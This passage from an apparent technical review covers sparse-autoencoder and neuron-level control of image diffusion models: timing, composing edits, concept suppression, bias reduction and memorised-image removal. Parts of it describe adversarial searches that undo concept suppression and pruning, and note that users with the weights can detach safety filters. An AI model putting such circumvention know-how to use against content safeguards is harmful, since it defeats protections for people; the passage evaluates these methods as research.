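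Yeung and colleagues tested the timing by switching the prompt, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points during generation. They estimated when the switch had happened from the times associated with the five features whose activity changed most. Over 1,160 images, the estimates from ReSAE were right 60% of the time. Those from the SAE trained on the original trajectories were right 25% of the time, no better than guessing, because they placed nearly every switch in the first interval.

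Separate SAEs, one for each point, can also detect timing well. A classifier trained on all the features identified the switch correctly in 63% of cases with the separate SAEs and 45% with ReSAE. But the separate SAEs have unrelated dictionaries, so following a feature from one point to the next requires matching the dictionaries afterwards.

Yeung and colleagues also compared ReSAE with a TIDE-style SAE on DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates images from category labels instead of prompts. They switched the label at one of three points during generation and trained a classifier to identify which one. Using five features, the classifier was right 62% of the time with ReSAE and 54% with the TIDE-style SAE, compared with 33% for guessing. But earlier switches change the picture more, so the size of the change partly reveals when the switch happened. When the researchers removed that information,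 the two methods were level with five features, but ReSAE was still more accurate when the classifier could use all of them.

Better timing information has not yet made steering more precise. When Yeung and colleagues compared steering methods at equal levels of image distortion, ReSAE had the largest gain, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. They studied only one layer in each model. They also did not settle what the individual features mean or whether those features cause the changes whose timing they record.

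## Can several units be combined to compose an image?

A user who wants a red dress, an evening sky and a watercolour finish has to change several units in the same run, and each change has to work alongside the others. If three edits each succeed 80% of the time and don't affect one another, all three succeed in 51% of images (0.8³). The rate is lower when the edits interfere with one another, and it can be higher when one edit helps another succeed.

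### Painting with groups of channels

Composition with units began in GANs. An earlier drawing tool, iGAN (2016), searched a GAN's random inputs for one that would produce a picture matching the user's drawing. Bau and colleagues replaced this search with direct control of the units, so that painting "tree" onto part of a scene turns on the tree channels at those positions. Each brush controls a combination of channels. In a church generator, more of the trees disappeared as the researchers switched off more tree channels.

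Bau, Strobelt and colleagues applied this kind of editing to real photographs in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (2020). Their examples include adding windows to a building, removing chairs from a room, and restyling the same trees for spring and autumn.

### Generating from features alone

In a GAN, the user paints onto a scene that the random input has already laid out. Surkov and colleagues tested how much of a picture a single SAE feature can supply in SDXL Turbo. They gave the model an empty prompt and, at one block, replaced everything the block would have added with a single feature at every position:

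$$h_{\text{out}}=h_{\text{in}}+\gamma\,k\,\mu\,f.$$

Here $f$ is the feature's decoder direction, $\mu$ is its average activity when it is on, $k$ is the number of features the dictionary normally keeps active, and $\gamma$ adjusts the strength. The factor $k$ makes up for the missing features. With $k=10$ and an average activity of 3, the feature gets an activity of 30.

Features from the composition block produced recognisable scenes, and features from the style block produced texture-like images. Features from the detail block produced abstract images that were hard to relate to what those features normally respond to.

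For the composition block, the researchers also measured how well the empty-prompt images matched descriptions of the features. GPT-4o wrote each description from images in which the feature was active, without seeing any of the empty-prompt images. The image-text similarity between the descriptions and the empty-prompt images averaged 0.19, compared with 0.12 for unrelated images and 0.25 for images that the image generator made from the descriptions. With one feature and no written prompt, the similarity was therefore a little over halfway between the scores for unrelated images and for images made with a written prompt.

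Every other block still runs normally, so the feature doesn't do this entirely by itself. With the seed the researchers used, the empty prompt alone produces something like a painting of green and brown countryside.

EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project page for this work, suggests using the empty-prompt images as previews, so users can see what a feature does before painting with it. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a similar tool called Paint With Ember. A user can paint a pyramid, an ocean wave and tall grass onto different parts of a blank canvas, and the generator turns them into one picture.

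An ordinary prompt also activates a combination of features. Surkov and colleagues listed the nine most active composition features for a picture of a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. One matched the sloth, two matched the tuxedo, and several matched party decorations. Lowering the strength of one feature removed the tents. Three features each affected the strings of lights, so removing all the lights could require changing several features.

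### How far each edit spreads

Painting several features into one picture works only if each edit stays roughly where the user puts it. In one example, Surkov and colleagues edited a picture several times in a row with style-block features, and each new texture left the rest of the image largely unchanged.

They also measured how far the effects of single features spread. For images that strongly activate a feature, they added ten times its existing contribution and compared the pixels before and after. The table gives the average colour change, out of a maximum of 765.

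| Block | Change where the feature is active | Change where it is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 128.9 | 105.6 |
| Detail | 88.6 | 37.1 |
| Style | 98.9 | 34.7 |

(The caption in the paper gives the two columns in the opposite order, but the text says that detail and style features act mainly inside their active areas, so the caption is probably wrong.)

Editing a composition feature in one area of an image changes the rest of the image almost as much as that area. Two such edits on opposite sides of an image are therefore likely to disturb each other, while two style edits should interfere much less. These figures come from editing one feature at a time, so they don't directly measure interference between two edits.

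### Two ways to stop a bat being a bat

Mazur and colleagues ran several joint interventions on FLUX.1-schnell, and annotators counted the results. The first extended the baseball-bat experiment by suppressing the features for "baseball bat" (the concept features) and those for related words (the context features), both separately and together. Each set had five features, whose activity the researchers multiplied by −15. Each condition covered 16 prompts with three seeds each, or 48 images.

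Suppressing the concept features replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images. Suppressing the context features did so in only 6.3%, and usually made the object unidentifiable instead. With both sets suppressed, one image (2.1%) still showed a recognisable bat.

The joint edit was only a small improvement on suppressing the context features alone. Subtracting the other outcomes from the 48 images shows that a recognisable bat remained in at most three with the context features suppressed, and in at most 13 with the concept features suppressed. If the two interventions worked independently, they would together leave a bat in about 48 × (13/48) × (3/48) ≈ 0.8 images. The observed count of one is close to this, so there is no sign that the two sets help or hinder each other.

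The counts also depend on what the judge accepts as a bat. Suppressing the context features preserved the shape but removed the identity in 87.5% of images according to the annotators, and in 37.5% of the same images according to a vision-language model, which classified many of the plain sticks as clear bats. The model's labels matched those of individual annotators only 49% of the time on this experiment, while the three annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time.

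### Turning a dog into a cat

Replacing one animal with another required two changes at once. In the attribution graph of a cat feature, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses cat features, although they called it a "dog suppressor". They then tried to turn dogs into cats in 12 scenes, with three seeds each, without changing the prompt.

| Features changed | Multiplier | Images with a cat, out of 36 |
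|---|---|---|
| Dog features | −60 | 1 (2.8%) |
| Cat-suppressing feature | −60 | 0 |
| Both | −20 for dog, −30 for the suppressor | 13 (36.1%) |

Changing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 images but almost never put a cat in its place. Changing both sets of features produced far more cats than expected from the two separate results, although nearly two thirds of the images still had no cat.

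The comparison is less clear than it could be because the two tests used different strengths. The joint test changed the dog features at −20, while the test that changed them alone used −60. A push of −60 may damage whatever dogs and cats have in common, such as fur and four legs, and leave nothing to turn into a cat. A fair control would change only the dog features, at −20.

A smaller test on colour gave a similar result. For a prompt asking for a red apple, suppressing the red features usually produced a green apple, and amplifying blue features had no visible effect. Doing both produced a blue apple with three of five random seeds. Mazur and colleagues did not repeat the test on a larger set of prompts.

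### Why effects don't simply add

A feature turns on only when its total input is above zero, so two edits that have no effect separately can turn it on together. Suppose a cat feature receives +3 from features for furry animals, −4 from dog features and −6 from the suppressor. The total is −7, so the cat feature is off. Removing only the dog features raises the total to −3, and removing only the suppressor raises it to −1, so the cat feature stays off in both cases. Removing both raises the total to +3, and the cat feature turns on.

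This can't be the whole explanation for the dogs and cats. The researchers multiplied the suppressor's activity by −60 rather than just removing it, which would turn the −6 in the example into +360. That should be more than enough to turn on the cat feature, yet no cat appeared. Mazur and colleagues point out that other features still carry the information that the animal is a dog. Perhaps the cat features turned on and later layers produced a dog anyway, or the network's response to such a large change is quite different from the linear sum in the graph.

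Later layers can also weaken an edit. Surkov and colleagues compared adding features at one layer of FLUX with adding the same features at 39 layers in a row. Adding them at 39 layers worked better for seven of the nine kinds of edit in RIEBench and needed strengths of only about 1, whereas adding them at one layer used strengths of up to 50. Neither method worked well for deleting objects or changing poses.

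Surkov and colleagues suspect that normalisation is the reason. Normalisation layers rescale each activation vector to a standard size, so adding a large amount in one direction shrinks the rest of the vector. In a simplified version that rescales vectors to length 1, an activation of (3, 4, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). If an edit adds 12 in the third direction, the result is (0.23, 0.31, 0.92), and the original content shrinks by more than half. Adding 1 instead gives (0.59, 0.78, 0.20), which leaves the original content almost intact. Several strong edits at the same position would therefore weaken one another as well as the original content.

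Adding more features doesn't overcome every limit. RIEBench transfers up to 640 features at once, but it adds the same combination at every position in a region, which is poorly suited to edits such as changing a pose or opening an umbrella. Surkov and colleagues also say that overall composition remains difficult to control, and that some features may work only when combined with features in other blocks.

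### Moving an object from left to right

Layout is easier to change through the text stream. Mazur and colleagues found one text feature for "left" and another for "right", each active on its own word regardless of which object the word describes. The graph of the image feature for red includes the "left" feature when the prompt puts a red house on the left, and the "right" feature when the prompt puts it on the right.

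The researchers tried to move the red object to the right half of the picture, using 16 prompts with five seeds each. Suppressing "left" with a multiplier of −10 succeeded in 39% of the 80 images. When they also amplified "right" by a factor of 10, the rate rose to 85%. As a check, they amplified "left" and suppressed "right", which should change nothing because the object was already on the left. The composition stayed the same in 97.5% of images.

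The 85% refers only to where the red object ended up. In Mazur and colleagues' example of a red house and a blue car, the paired edit put both objects on the right. Suppressing "left" alone at −30 gave a mirror image, with the two objects swapped. The single edit might therefore work better for swapping two objects.

The paired edit works only within a narrow range of strengths:

| Strength of the paired edit | Result |
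|---|---|
| 3 | Composition unchanged in 98.8% of images |
| 10 | Red object on the right in 85% |
| 30 | Image unrecognisable in 59 of 80 cases (74%) |
| 100 | Image unrecognisable in 74 of 80 cases (93%) |

Suppressing "left" alone at −30 still moved the red object in 78% of images, so a strength that is usable for one feature can ruin the picture when a second feature is changed too. The damage might come from the combination or from amplifying "right" so strongly. Testing "right" alone at 30 would show which. In either case, a user can't assume that strengths found to be safe for two features separately will be safe together.

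### Building a style from several features

A style is a good candidate for composition because it has several ingredients. Mazur and colleagues found an image feature for watercolour whose graph showed that it drew on five other features, none of them about the object in the picture. Three are in the image stream, including one for clouds and steam and one for brightly multicoloured things such as flags. The other two are in the text stream, one for words such as "light haze" and "smoke" and one for phrases such as "pastel-coloured".

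In a watercolour portrait of a cat, suppressing all five features made the picture more realistic, and amplifying them gave looser washes of colour, but the cat itself didn't change. This is only an example. The researchers didn't measure the effect because, they said, style has no yes-or-no test of success. The example also doesn't show that all five features are needed, or that they work better than the watercolour feature alone.

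*LouvreSAE* (Panda, Fein and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on a larger scale. It used Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that can generate a picture from a single vector of 1,280 numbers describing a whole image. The paper's SAE splits this vector into features from a dictionary of 20,480, about 32 of which are active for a typical image. The training data included several million artworks and art-related images.

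To capture an artist's style, they run 40 of the artist's pictures through the SAE and keep the features that are active in at least 60% of them. If "thick brushwork" is active in 30 of the 40, it stays, while "haystack", active in 10, drops out. The idea is that style recurs throughout an artist's work while the subjects vary. The method then adds all the remaining features to the vector $E$ of the picture that the user wants to restyle:

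$$E'=E+\alpha\sum_j S\,\bar a_j\,f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $\bar a_j$ is its average activity in the pictures where it is active. With the settings $S=5$ and $\alpha=2$, each feature enters at ten times its usual activity.

Because the features have names, a user can inspect the combination and adjust a single feature. For example, the profiles of Cézanne and Renoir share many features, but thick brushwork is stronger in Cézanne's.

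Panda and colleagues compared the method with B-LoRA, which trains a small add-on for each style, and with InstantStyle and StyleShot, which take a style from a reference image. They also replaced their own dictionary with an existing one trained without extra art. The table shows how well the results matched the artist's name and the original subject (higher is better for both), and how much the picture changed overall.

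| Method | Match to style | Match to subject | Change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-LoRA | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| InstantStyle | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| StyleShot | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Existing dictionary | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| LouvreSAE dictionary | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

LouvreSAE matched the style best, and it matched the subject better than the three methods that don't use an SAE. But it changed the picture more than InstantStyle and StyleShot, and a separate measure of content gave the same result. Those methods also run on different generators, so the differences may not all come from how they represent style. The two dictionaries can be compared more directly because both ran on Kandinsky. The art dictionary gave a stronger style but preserved the subject less well.

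Mixing in more features did not make the results worse. Panda and colleagues added features to an artist's profile by lowering the threshold for including them from 80% of the artist's pictures to 40%. The match to the style rose from 0.239 to 0.280, and the change to the picture fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.72. Features that regularly occur together in real paintings may be easier to combine than those of a dog and a cat, which conflict when applied to the same animal.

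Interference occurs mainly between style and subject. Impressionist brushwork mostly appears in pictures of landscapes and gardens, so the SAE may learn the two together, and a profile meant to add brushstrokes can also add a garden. Panda and colleagues acknowledge this leakage but consider it useful in some cases, because layout and perspective can be part of an artist's style. They say that users can mix several artists' styles by adding their profiles, but they did not measure whether the mixtures show each style.

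### Learning a combined edit

Researchers can train one intervention that acts on many layers together, instead of choosing features and strengths by hand. Prakash and colleagues argue that existing tools make it hard to combine changes across a model, because most work only at fixed layers or steps. Their toolkit, DreamReader, includes LoReFT, a method that learns a change limited to a few directions in each layer's activations. They trained it on about 1,000 prompts with and without spectacles, then applied it to the cross-attention layers of SDXL Turbo at all four steps.

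The best place to intervene depended on the prompt. Changing 24 layers in the first part of the U-Net gave Simba, the cartoon lion, spectacles. To give the film pirate Jack Sparrow spectacles, changing 36 layers in the last part worked best, but this lowered the image's similarity to the original prompt from 0.32 to 0.25. These results are single images, and Prakash and colleagues say that other prompts remained difficult.

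## Does switching off units remove what a model has learned?

The same features that add a style to a picture can also keep one out. People do this with three different aims. Some want to suppress a concept entirely, such as cars or a certain artist's style. Some want to reduce a social bias by changing proportions, such as by including more women among the pictures of doctors. Others want to prevent copying, so that the model stops reproducing one particular photograph of a car but still draws other cars.

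If switching off units changes a model's output, that doesn't show the model has lost anything it learned. An intervention suppresses content if the model stops producing it in normal use but can easily produce it again when someone undoes the intervention or tries a different input. It removes content if the model can no longer produce it more easily than material it never learned. Suppression may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it is much weaker protection when users have their own copy of the weights.

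### Suppressing styles and objects

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used SAE features to suppress concepts in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for this task, that had been fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 objects. To decide where to intervene, they ablated the U-Net's cross-attention blocks one at a time. Ablating one block removed the style almost completely, and ablating another did the most damage to objects. They trained a dictionary of 20,480 features for each of these two blocks, using activations from all 50 denoising steps.

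To find the features for a concept, they use the same kind of score as Surkov and colleagues did for the pig and the bunny, but average each feature's activity over many prompts with and without the concept. They score the features separately at each step, so the chosen features can change as the image forms. Very few features score highly. One feature per step was enough for a style, and about two for an object.

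SAeUron does more than switch these features off. When a chosen feature is more active than its average over all the validation prompts, the method replaces its activity $f$ with

$$f'=\gamma\,\mu_i(c)\,f,$$

where $\gamma$ is negative and $\mu_i(c)$ is the average activity of feature $i$ on prompts that contain the concept $c$. Suppose a butterfly feature has an average activity of 2 on butterfly prompts, its current activity is 3, and $\gamma$ is −5. The new activity is −5 × 2 × 3 = −30, whereas ablation would give 0. The method therefore pushes the image away from butterflies. It leaves the feature alone when its activity is below average, which helps protect images without butterflies, and it adds back whatever the SAE failed to copy.

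UnlearnCanvas measures the result with image classifiers. The table shows the percentage of images in which the classifiers no longer recognise the unwanted style or object, and the percentages in which they still recognise other content. ESD and SalUn, included for comparison, retrain the generator's weights.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
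|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |

The removal rates are meaningful only alongside the other columns, because a picture of pure noise would count as a successful removal. SAeUron has the best overall balance for styles. For objects it comes second to SalUn, and in nearly a quarter of cases the classifier no longer recognises the style. A multiplier of −1 worked for every style, but the researchers had to tune it separately for each object, using values from −1 to −30.

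There is good evidence that the style features affect style. When Cywiński and Deja amplified them while generating images from an empty prompt, the images took on the corresponding styles.

SAeUron can also suppress several concepts together, because each concept adds only a few features to the list. In a test that removed six styles one after another, it preserved the remaining content much better than the methods that retrain the model.

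### Attacks, speed and unfamiliar styles

Researchers use automated attacks to test how firmly a method blocks a concept. These attacks search for text that brings the concept back when added to the start of the prompt. One such attack hardly changed SAeUron's success at removing styles but sharply reduced its success at removing objects.

Cywiński and Deja attribute the drop with objects to the classifier. When an object is removed and nothing replaces it, the classifier still outputs labels, and the attack counts as successful if one of them happens to be the missing object. As evidence, they report that the average similarity between the images and the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240. This is a reasonable explanation for much of the drop. But an average could hide a minority of images in which the object did return, and having people count those images would settle the question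 better.

Cywiński and Deja say that running the SAE slows generation by about 10%. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) measured a slowdown of 2.6%, from 3.55 to 3.64 seconds per image. Both slowdowns are small. Training the two dictionaries took more compute, at 28 and 59 hours on a single GPU.

A more serious weakness is that the method works less well on styles missing from the SAE's training data. Cywiński and Deja trained another SAE on only 25 of the 50 styles. It removed those styles 99.8% of the time and the other 25 51% of the time. Trying to remove a missing style also did more harm to the other styles, which the classifier recognised in only 67% of images, compared with 99% when the removed style was in the training data. The SAE probably has no separate feature for many of the missing styles, so the best match is a feature that several styles share.

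### Training one feature for each concept

Cassano and colleagues tried to make suppression more reliable by telling the SAE which concepts to learn. An ordinary SAE may split a concept across several features, and an engineer then has to find out how many to suppress and how strongly. SAEmnesia starts from an ordinary SAE and assigns each concept to the feature with the highest score for it. Further training adds a penalty for every concept present in the prompt:

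$$-\log\sigma(v),\qquad \sigma(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}},$$

where $v$ is the assigned feature's value before the SAE keeps only the largest ones. At $v=-3$ the penalty is 3.05, and at $v=3$ it is 0.05, so training pushes the assigned feature to be active whenever its concept appears. Other penalties limit the total activity and discourage object features from being active together with style features.

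For flowers, the highest feature score rose from 0.017 to 0.040. Over the 20 objects, the average multiplier needed for suppression shrank from −21 to −7. Tuning also became simpler, because SAEmnesia tests only seven multipliers for each concept, while SAeUron tests each of those multipliers with 30 possible numbers of features, or 210 combinations.

The average of the three object measures rose to 91.5%, compared with 82.3% when Cassano and colleagues ran SAeUron themselves. Most of the improvement came from keeping the style intact (88.5% compared with 74.1%). SalUn still did better on objects, at 94.3%.

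The link between concepts and features is less exclusive than the design suggests. The penalty encourages a feature to be active when its concept is present, but doesn't directly discourage it from being active at other times. Nothing in the training separates one object from another either. In the version that Cassano and colleagues use for their main results, cats and dogs shared their most active feature at 10 denoising steps, the same number as in SAeUron.

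Removing many objects together remains difficult. After nine of the 20 objects were targeted for removal, SAEmnesia suppressed them in 92% of images and SAeUron in 64%. But content that should have stayed was recognized only 61% of the time on average with SAEmnesia and 48% with SAeUron.

Supervision also helped little with concepts outside the training set. In a repeat of the test with half the styles, SAEmnesia removed 53% of the unseen styles and SAeUron removed 51%.

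For nudity, suppressing one feature wasn't enough. A detector flagged 743 body parts in images that unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from risky I2P prompts. Suppressing one SAEmnesia feature reduced this to 47, and suppressing two reduced it to nine. SAeUron needed to suppress 205 features to reduce it to 18. SAEmnesia may have needed two features because the researchers trained it on two prompts, one about a man and one about a woman.

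Under the attack that had weakened SAeUron, SAEmnesia's removal rate for objects fell from 97.6% to 57.5%, while SAeUron's fell from 83.7% to 34.2%. If many of these failures are chance results from the classifier, as Cywiński and Deja argue, both methods are more robust than they appear here. Another attack, which doesn't use the model's internals, lowered SAEmnesia's rate only from 97.5% to 97.0%.

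Concept Steerers, a 2025 method by Kim and Ghadiyaram, intervenes earlier, before the text reaches cross-attention. As Cassano and colleagues describe it, the method trains an SAE on the text encoder's output, finds the features for a concept, and changes them so that the image model receives text vectors in which the concept is weaker. Cassano and colleagues argue that attacks on deeper parts of the model can get around this. The method also doesn't protect against someone who gives the image model different text vectors directly, because those never pass through the edited part.

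All three SAE methods suppress concepts without removing them, because they don't change the generator's weights. Cassano and colleagues present this as an advantage, since detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly. An operator can correct a mistake or apply different rules for different users. But anyone with a copy of the model can also detach the SAE, just as they could detach a monitor.

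### Reducing a social bias

Reducing a bias requires a different kind of control, because the goal is a proportion across many images. Suppose a model draws a man in 90 of every 100 pictures of a doctor, and suppressing a certain feature reliably turns the man into a woman. Suppressing it in every run would give 100 women, which is even less balanced. Suppressing it in a random 44% of runs would change about 40 of the 90 men, leaving about 50 of each. The right percentage of runs depends on the prompt, because the model may start from a very different proportion for nurses or engineers.

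*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi et al., 2025) presents DiffLens, a method for finding the features that drive attributes such as gender and race and adjusting them to change how often each group appears. Shi and colleagues report that it shifts the proportions while preserving image quality, both in models that take prompts and in models that don't.

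A method that balances the gender of the people a model draws for "a doctor" should not remove what the model has learned about gender, because the model must still draw a man or a woman when the prompt specifies one. Tests of such a method should therefore include both prompts that specify gender and prompts that don't.

### Finding the neurons that trigger a copy

Copying one training image is a much narrower fault than drawing an unwanted concept. Researchers have listed 500 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy training data. For 112 of them, the model reproduces a whole image almost pixel for pixel, whatever the seed. For the other 388, it copies only part of an image, such as the background or layout.

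In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched the cross-attention layers for the units behind this copying. They treated each coordinate of the text tokens' value vectors as a neuron, so switching one off blocks part of what the prompt contributes. They searched the first half and middle of the U-Net because blocking the value vectors there had the largest effect on copying.

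The method, NeMo, uses a fast test for whether the model is about to copy a training image. Different seeds usually lead to different pictures, but with a memorised prompt they all lead to the same one, and this shows at the first denoising step. NeMo runs that step with ten seeds, subtracts the starting noise from each noise prediction, and measures how similar the results are. A prompt counts as memorised if the highest similarity between the results from any two seeds exceeds 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary prompts.

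NeMo then looks for neurons that respond unusually strongly to the memorised prompt:

$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's average absolute activity on this prompt, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activity on ordinary prompts. A neuron that normally averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a $z$ of 6 if its activity rises to 0.50. NeMo first switches off every neuron whose $z$ is above 5 or below −5. If the results from different seeds are still too similar, it lowers the limit by 0.25 and repeats the test. It also adds the most active neurons in each layer, because a neuron with naturally variable activity could matter without having an unusual $z$.

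This gives too many candidates, so NeMo switches them back on to find which ones matter. It reactivates one layer's candidates at a time and drops them from the list if the similarity stays below the limit. It then does the same for each remaining neuron. This reduces the median number of neurons from 26.5 to four for prompts that produce exact copies, and from 674.5 to 21 for those that produce partial copies.

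For exact copies, switching off the final set reduced the median similarity between generated and training images from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers only reduced it to 0.80. For 28 of the prompts, a single neuron was enough. Two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the exact copies. FID on ordinary captions changed little even with 750 neurons switched off.

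NeMo finds a small set of neurons such that switching them off is enough to stop the model copying an image from a given prompt. The small size of the set doesn't mean that those neurons contain the image. If copying requires two neurons to be active together, switching off either one prevents it, and NeMo would keep only one of them. Hintersdorf and colleagues write in places as if these neurons do the memorising, but they also give a more careful account, in which the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the U-Net, such as its convolutional and fully connected layers, carry it out.

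### Recovering images after pruning

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NeMo really removes memorised images. All five researchers behind NeMo took part. The paper also tested Wanda, a pruning method that other researchers had adapted from language models. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations it receives. It then prunes the 1% of weights that score highest on memorised prompts compared with an empty prompt. The version tested works on fully connected layers in the U-Net's transformer blocks.

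Both methods choose what to prune using one known prompt for each image. To find out whether other inputs still produce the same image, Kowalczuk and colleagues used an automated search called DoRI. It adjusts the text vectors given to the image model, even to values that no real words could produce, and leaves the pruned weights unchanged. The researchers then generated ten images from the adjusted vectors and counted the training image as reproduced if at least one closely matched it.

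| Treatment of the model | Reproduced from the original prompt | Reproduced after the search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | not needed |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0% | 2% |

NeMo may look worse here than in its original evaluation partly because one close match in ten images now counts as a failure. The original evaluation used a median, which can be low even if some images are still copies.

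A search like this might not prove anything, because with enough time it can make the model produce any picture. It adjusts text vectors containing 59,136 numbers, far more than the 16,384 in the compressed image. When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran it for much longer on 100 ordinary photographs, it reproduced all of them.

The evidence therefore comes from how quickly the search succeeds. The search needed about ten times the researchers' limit to reproduce ordinary images, and within the limit it reproduced none of them in the main test and 2% in a more detailed one. Even pictures the model had generated itself took about four times the limit. After pruning with NeMo, by contrast, a single small adjustment brought back 73% of the memorised images. The pruned models evidently still contain something specific to these images.

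Even when the search started from random vectors instead of near the original prompt, it recovered 99% of the images after NeMo and 78% after Wanda.

Kowalczuk and colleagues accept that pruning is still a useful first layer of protection against ordinary prompts. Their search needs the training image itself and full access to the model, so it can test a model but is unlikely to help someone steal an unknown picture. They also tried an existing attack that looks for actual wording, and it recovered none of the images after pruning. Pruning falls short when the goal is deletion, for example when someone asks for a photograph to be removed from a model that anyone can download.

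### Pruning more weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether more pruning would stop a model from producing an image by repeating NeMo for up to five rounds. In each round, they searched for new text vectors that still produced the image, then pruned the neurons that responded to them. After the fifth round, the search still recovered 99% of the images.

Wanda did work when it pruned enough weights. The search recovered 8% of the memorised images with 5% of the weights pruned, and 1% with 10% pruned. But FID rose from 14.4 in the original model to 25.5 and 37.3 respectively. The pruning also damaged related content. Many of the memorised images show people, for instance, and the 10% of weights that Wanda pruned included some that the model needs to draw people in general. Reworded versions of the memorised prompts produced lower-quality images that matched the text less well than before.

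### Is a memorised image stored in one place?

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude from this and three further tests that memorisation isn't local. They ran the search for one memorised image from 100 random starting points. Every run reproduced the image, but the resulting text vectors were further apart on average than the starting points.

Next, they compared the activity that these 100 inputs caused inside the model. It varied about as much as the activity caused by 100 prompts for different memorised images. Finally, they used NeMo and Wanda to select weights to prune for each input. Wanda's selections for two inputs usually overlapped by less than 60%. NeMo's overlapped by about 60% in the first layer and more than 80% in the others, but part of that agreement is artificial, because NeMo found nothing to prune in three of the seven layers and the researchers counted this as perfect agreement.

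These tests show that many routes lead to the same image, but they are weaker evidence about where the image is stored. The comparison of activity covers only the first denoising step, when the routes may not yet have converged. The comparison of weights covers only the layers where NeMo and Wanda operate, and Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that signs of locality could exist elsewhere. Their results fit well with the earlier view of NeMo's neurons as triggers, since blocking one trigger would leave the other triggers and the image in place.

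Memorised content seems easier to isolate in a small add-on. Many users customise a generator with a LoRA, a compact set of weight changes trained on a few pictures, and share it without the pictures. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a LoRA into directions and measured how closely each one matched the main directions in the original model's weights. To make some LoRAs memorise images, they included 50 images in the training data 50 times each.

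Keeping only the directions that matched well reduced copying to the level of the original model, and the images looked as good as before or better. Copying continued and quality fell when only the poorly matched directions were kept. In a broader test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a gentler version of the filter reduced similarity to training images from 0.74–0.93 to 0.52–0.68.

So memorised content can be concentrated in some parts of the weights, at least in an add-on that has just learned it. Each of these directions combines many weights, so they aren't the kind of unit NeMo looks for. The similarity scores also measure what the model generates from prompts, which is the kind of evidence that had made pruning look successful.

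### Fine-tuning the whole model

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose retraining all the weights instead of looking for the right ones to delete. They first use a pruned model to generate substitute pictures, which have the same subject and style as the memorised image but aren't copies of it. During training, they repeatedly search for text vectors that make the model reproduce the memorised image, and train it to produce the substitutes from those vectors instead. They mix in ordinary captioned images so that the model keeps its other abilities.

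After five passes over the memorised images, the search could recover only 2% of them. Image quality, measured by FID, improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. Other kinds of retraining did much worse in the same test, with the search recovering 39% of the images after SISS, a method for making a model forget individual images, and 98% after ESD, which targets whole concepts. Fine-tuning only a LoRA add-on also failed.

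The 2% comes from a search of the same length as those used in training. When the researchers doubled the length and started from random vectors, they recovered 29% of the images. A search of that length recovers about 8% of ordinary images, although that control started from the images' own captions rather than random vectors. So the first version of the fine-tuned model probably still contained traces of some memorised images. Using longer searches during training largely solved this, as the doubled search then recovered only 5%. FID was 14.4, the same as in the original model. This comes close to removal, if removal means that memorised images are no easier to produce than unfamiliar ones.

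Fine-tuning takes more computing power than pruning, and the operator must already know which images the model has memorised. Because of that requirement, nearly all the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only model with a large public list of memorised images. Later models have no such list because their developers removed more of the duplicates from the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.

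Kowalczuk and colleagues found 32 memorised images in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and repeated the main test on them. The search recovered all 32 after NeMo, 53% after Wanda and 6% after fine-tuning. The pattern is the same, but the sample is small and the two models are closely related. Neither is a diffusion transformer, so these experiments don't show whether pruning a model like FLUX would hide a memorised image or remove it.

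## How well do unit controls carry over to other models and tests?

A control can carry over to another model in two ways. Researchers can reuse the same units, for example by adding a feature's direction from one model to the activations of another. Or they can repeat the method by training a new dictionary on the other model and searching it for suitable features. Reuse saves more work, because researchers can keep a good feature when a new version of the model comes out. Repeating the method shows that it works on more than one network, but researchers have to find every feature again. The safety monitors described earlier carry over only in this second, weaker way, since most of them have to be fitted to each generator separately.

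### Reusing the same features

The clearest cases of reuse involve closely related models. Surkov and colleagues trained their dictionaries on SDXL Turbo running for one step. They then applied them, without further training, to SDXL Turbo running for four steps and to the original SDXL running for 20. A dictionary processes one image position at a time, so it also fits SDXL's larger grid.

Over 100 images, the dictionaries copied the activations well at every step of both processes, and the active features soon settled. RIEBench measured how well the features steer the picture in the four-step process. For the original SDXL, the only evidence of steering is example pictures, such as a pirate whose face takes on a tiger's fur. Example pictures are also the only evidence for features from one-step FLUX.1-schnell that the researchers added to FLUX.1-dev, a slower model that ran for 25 steps.

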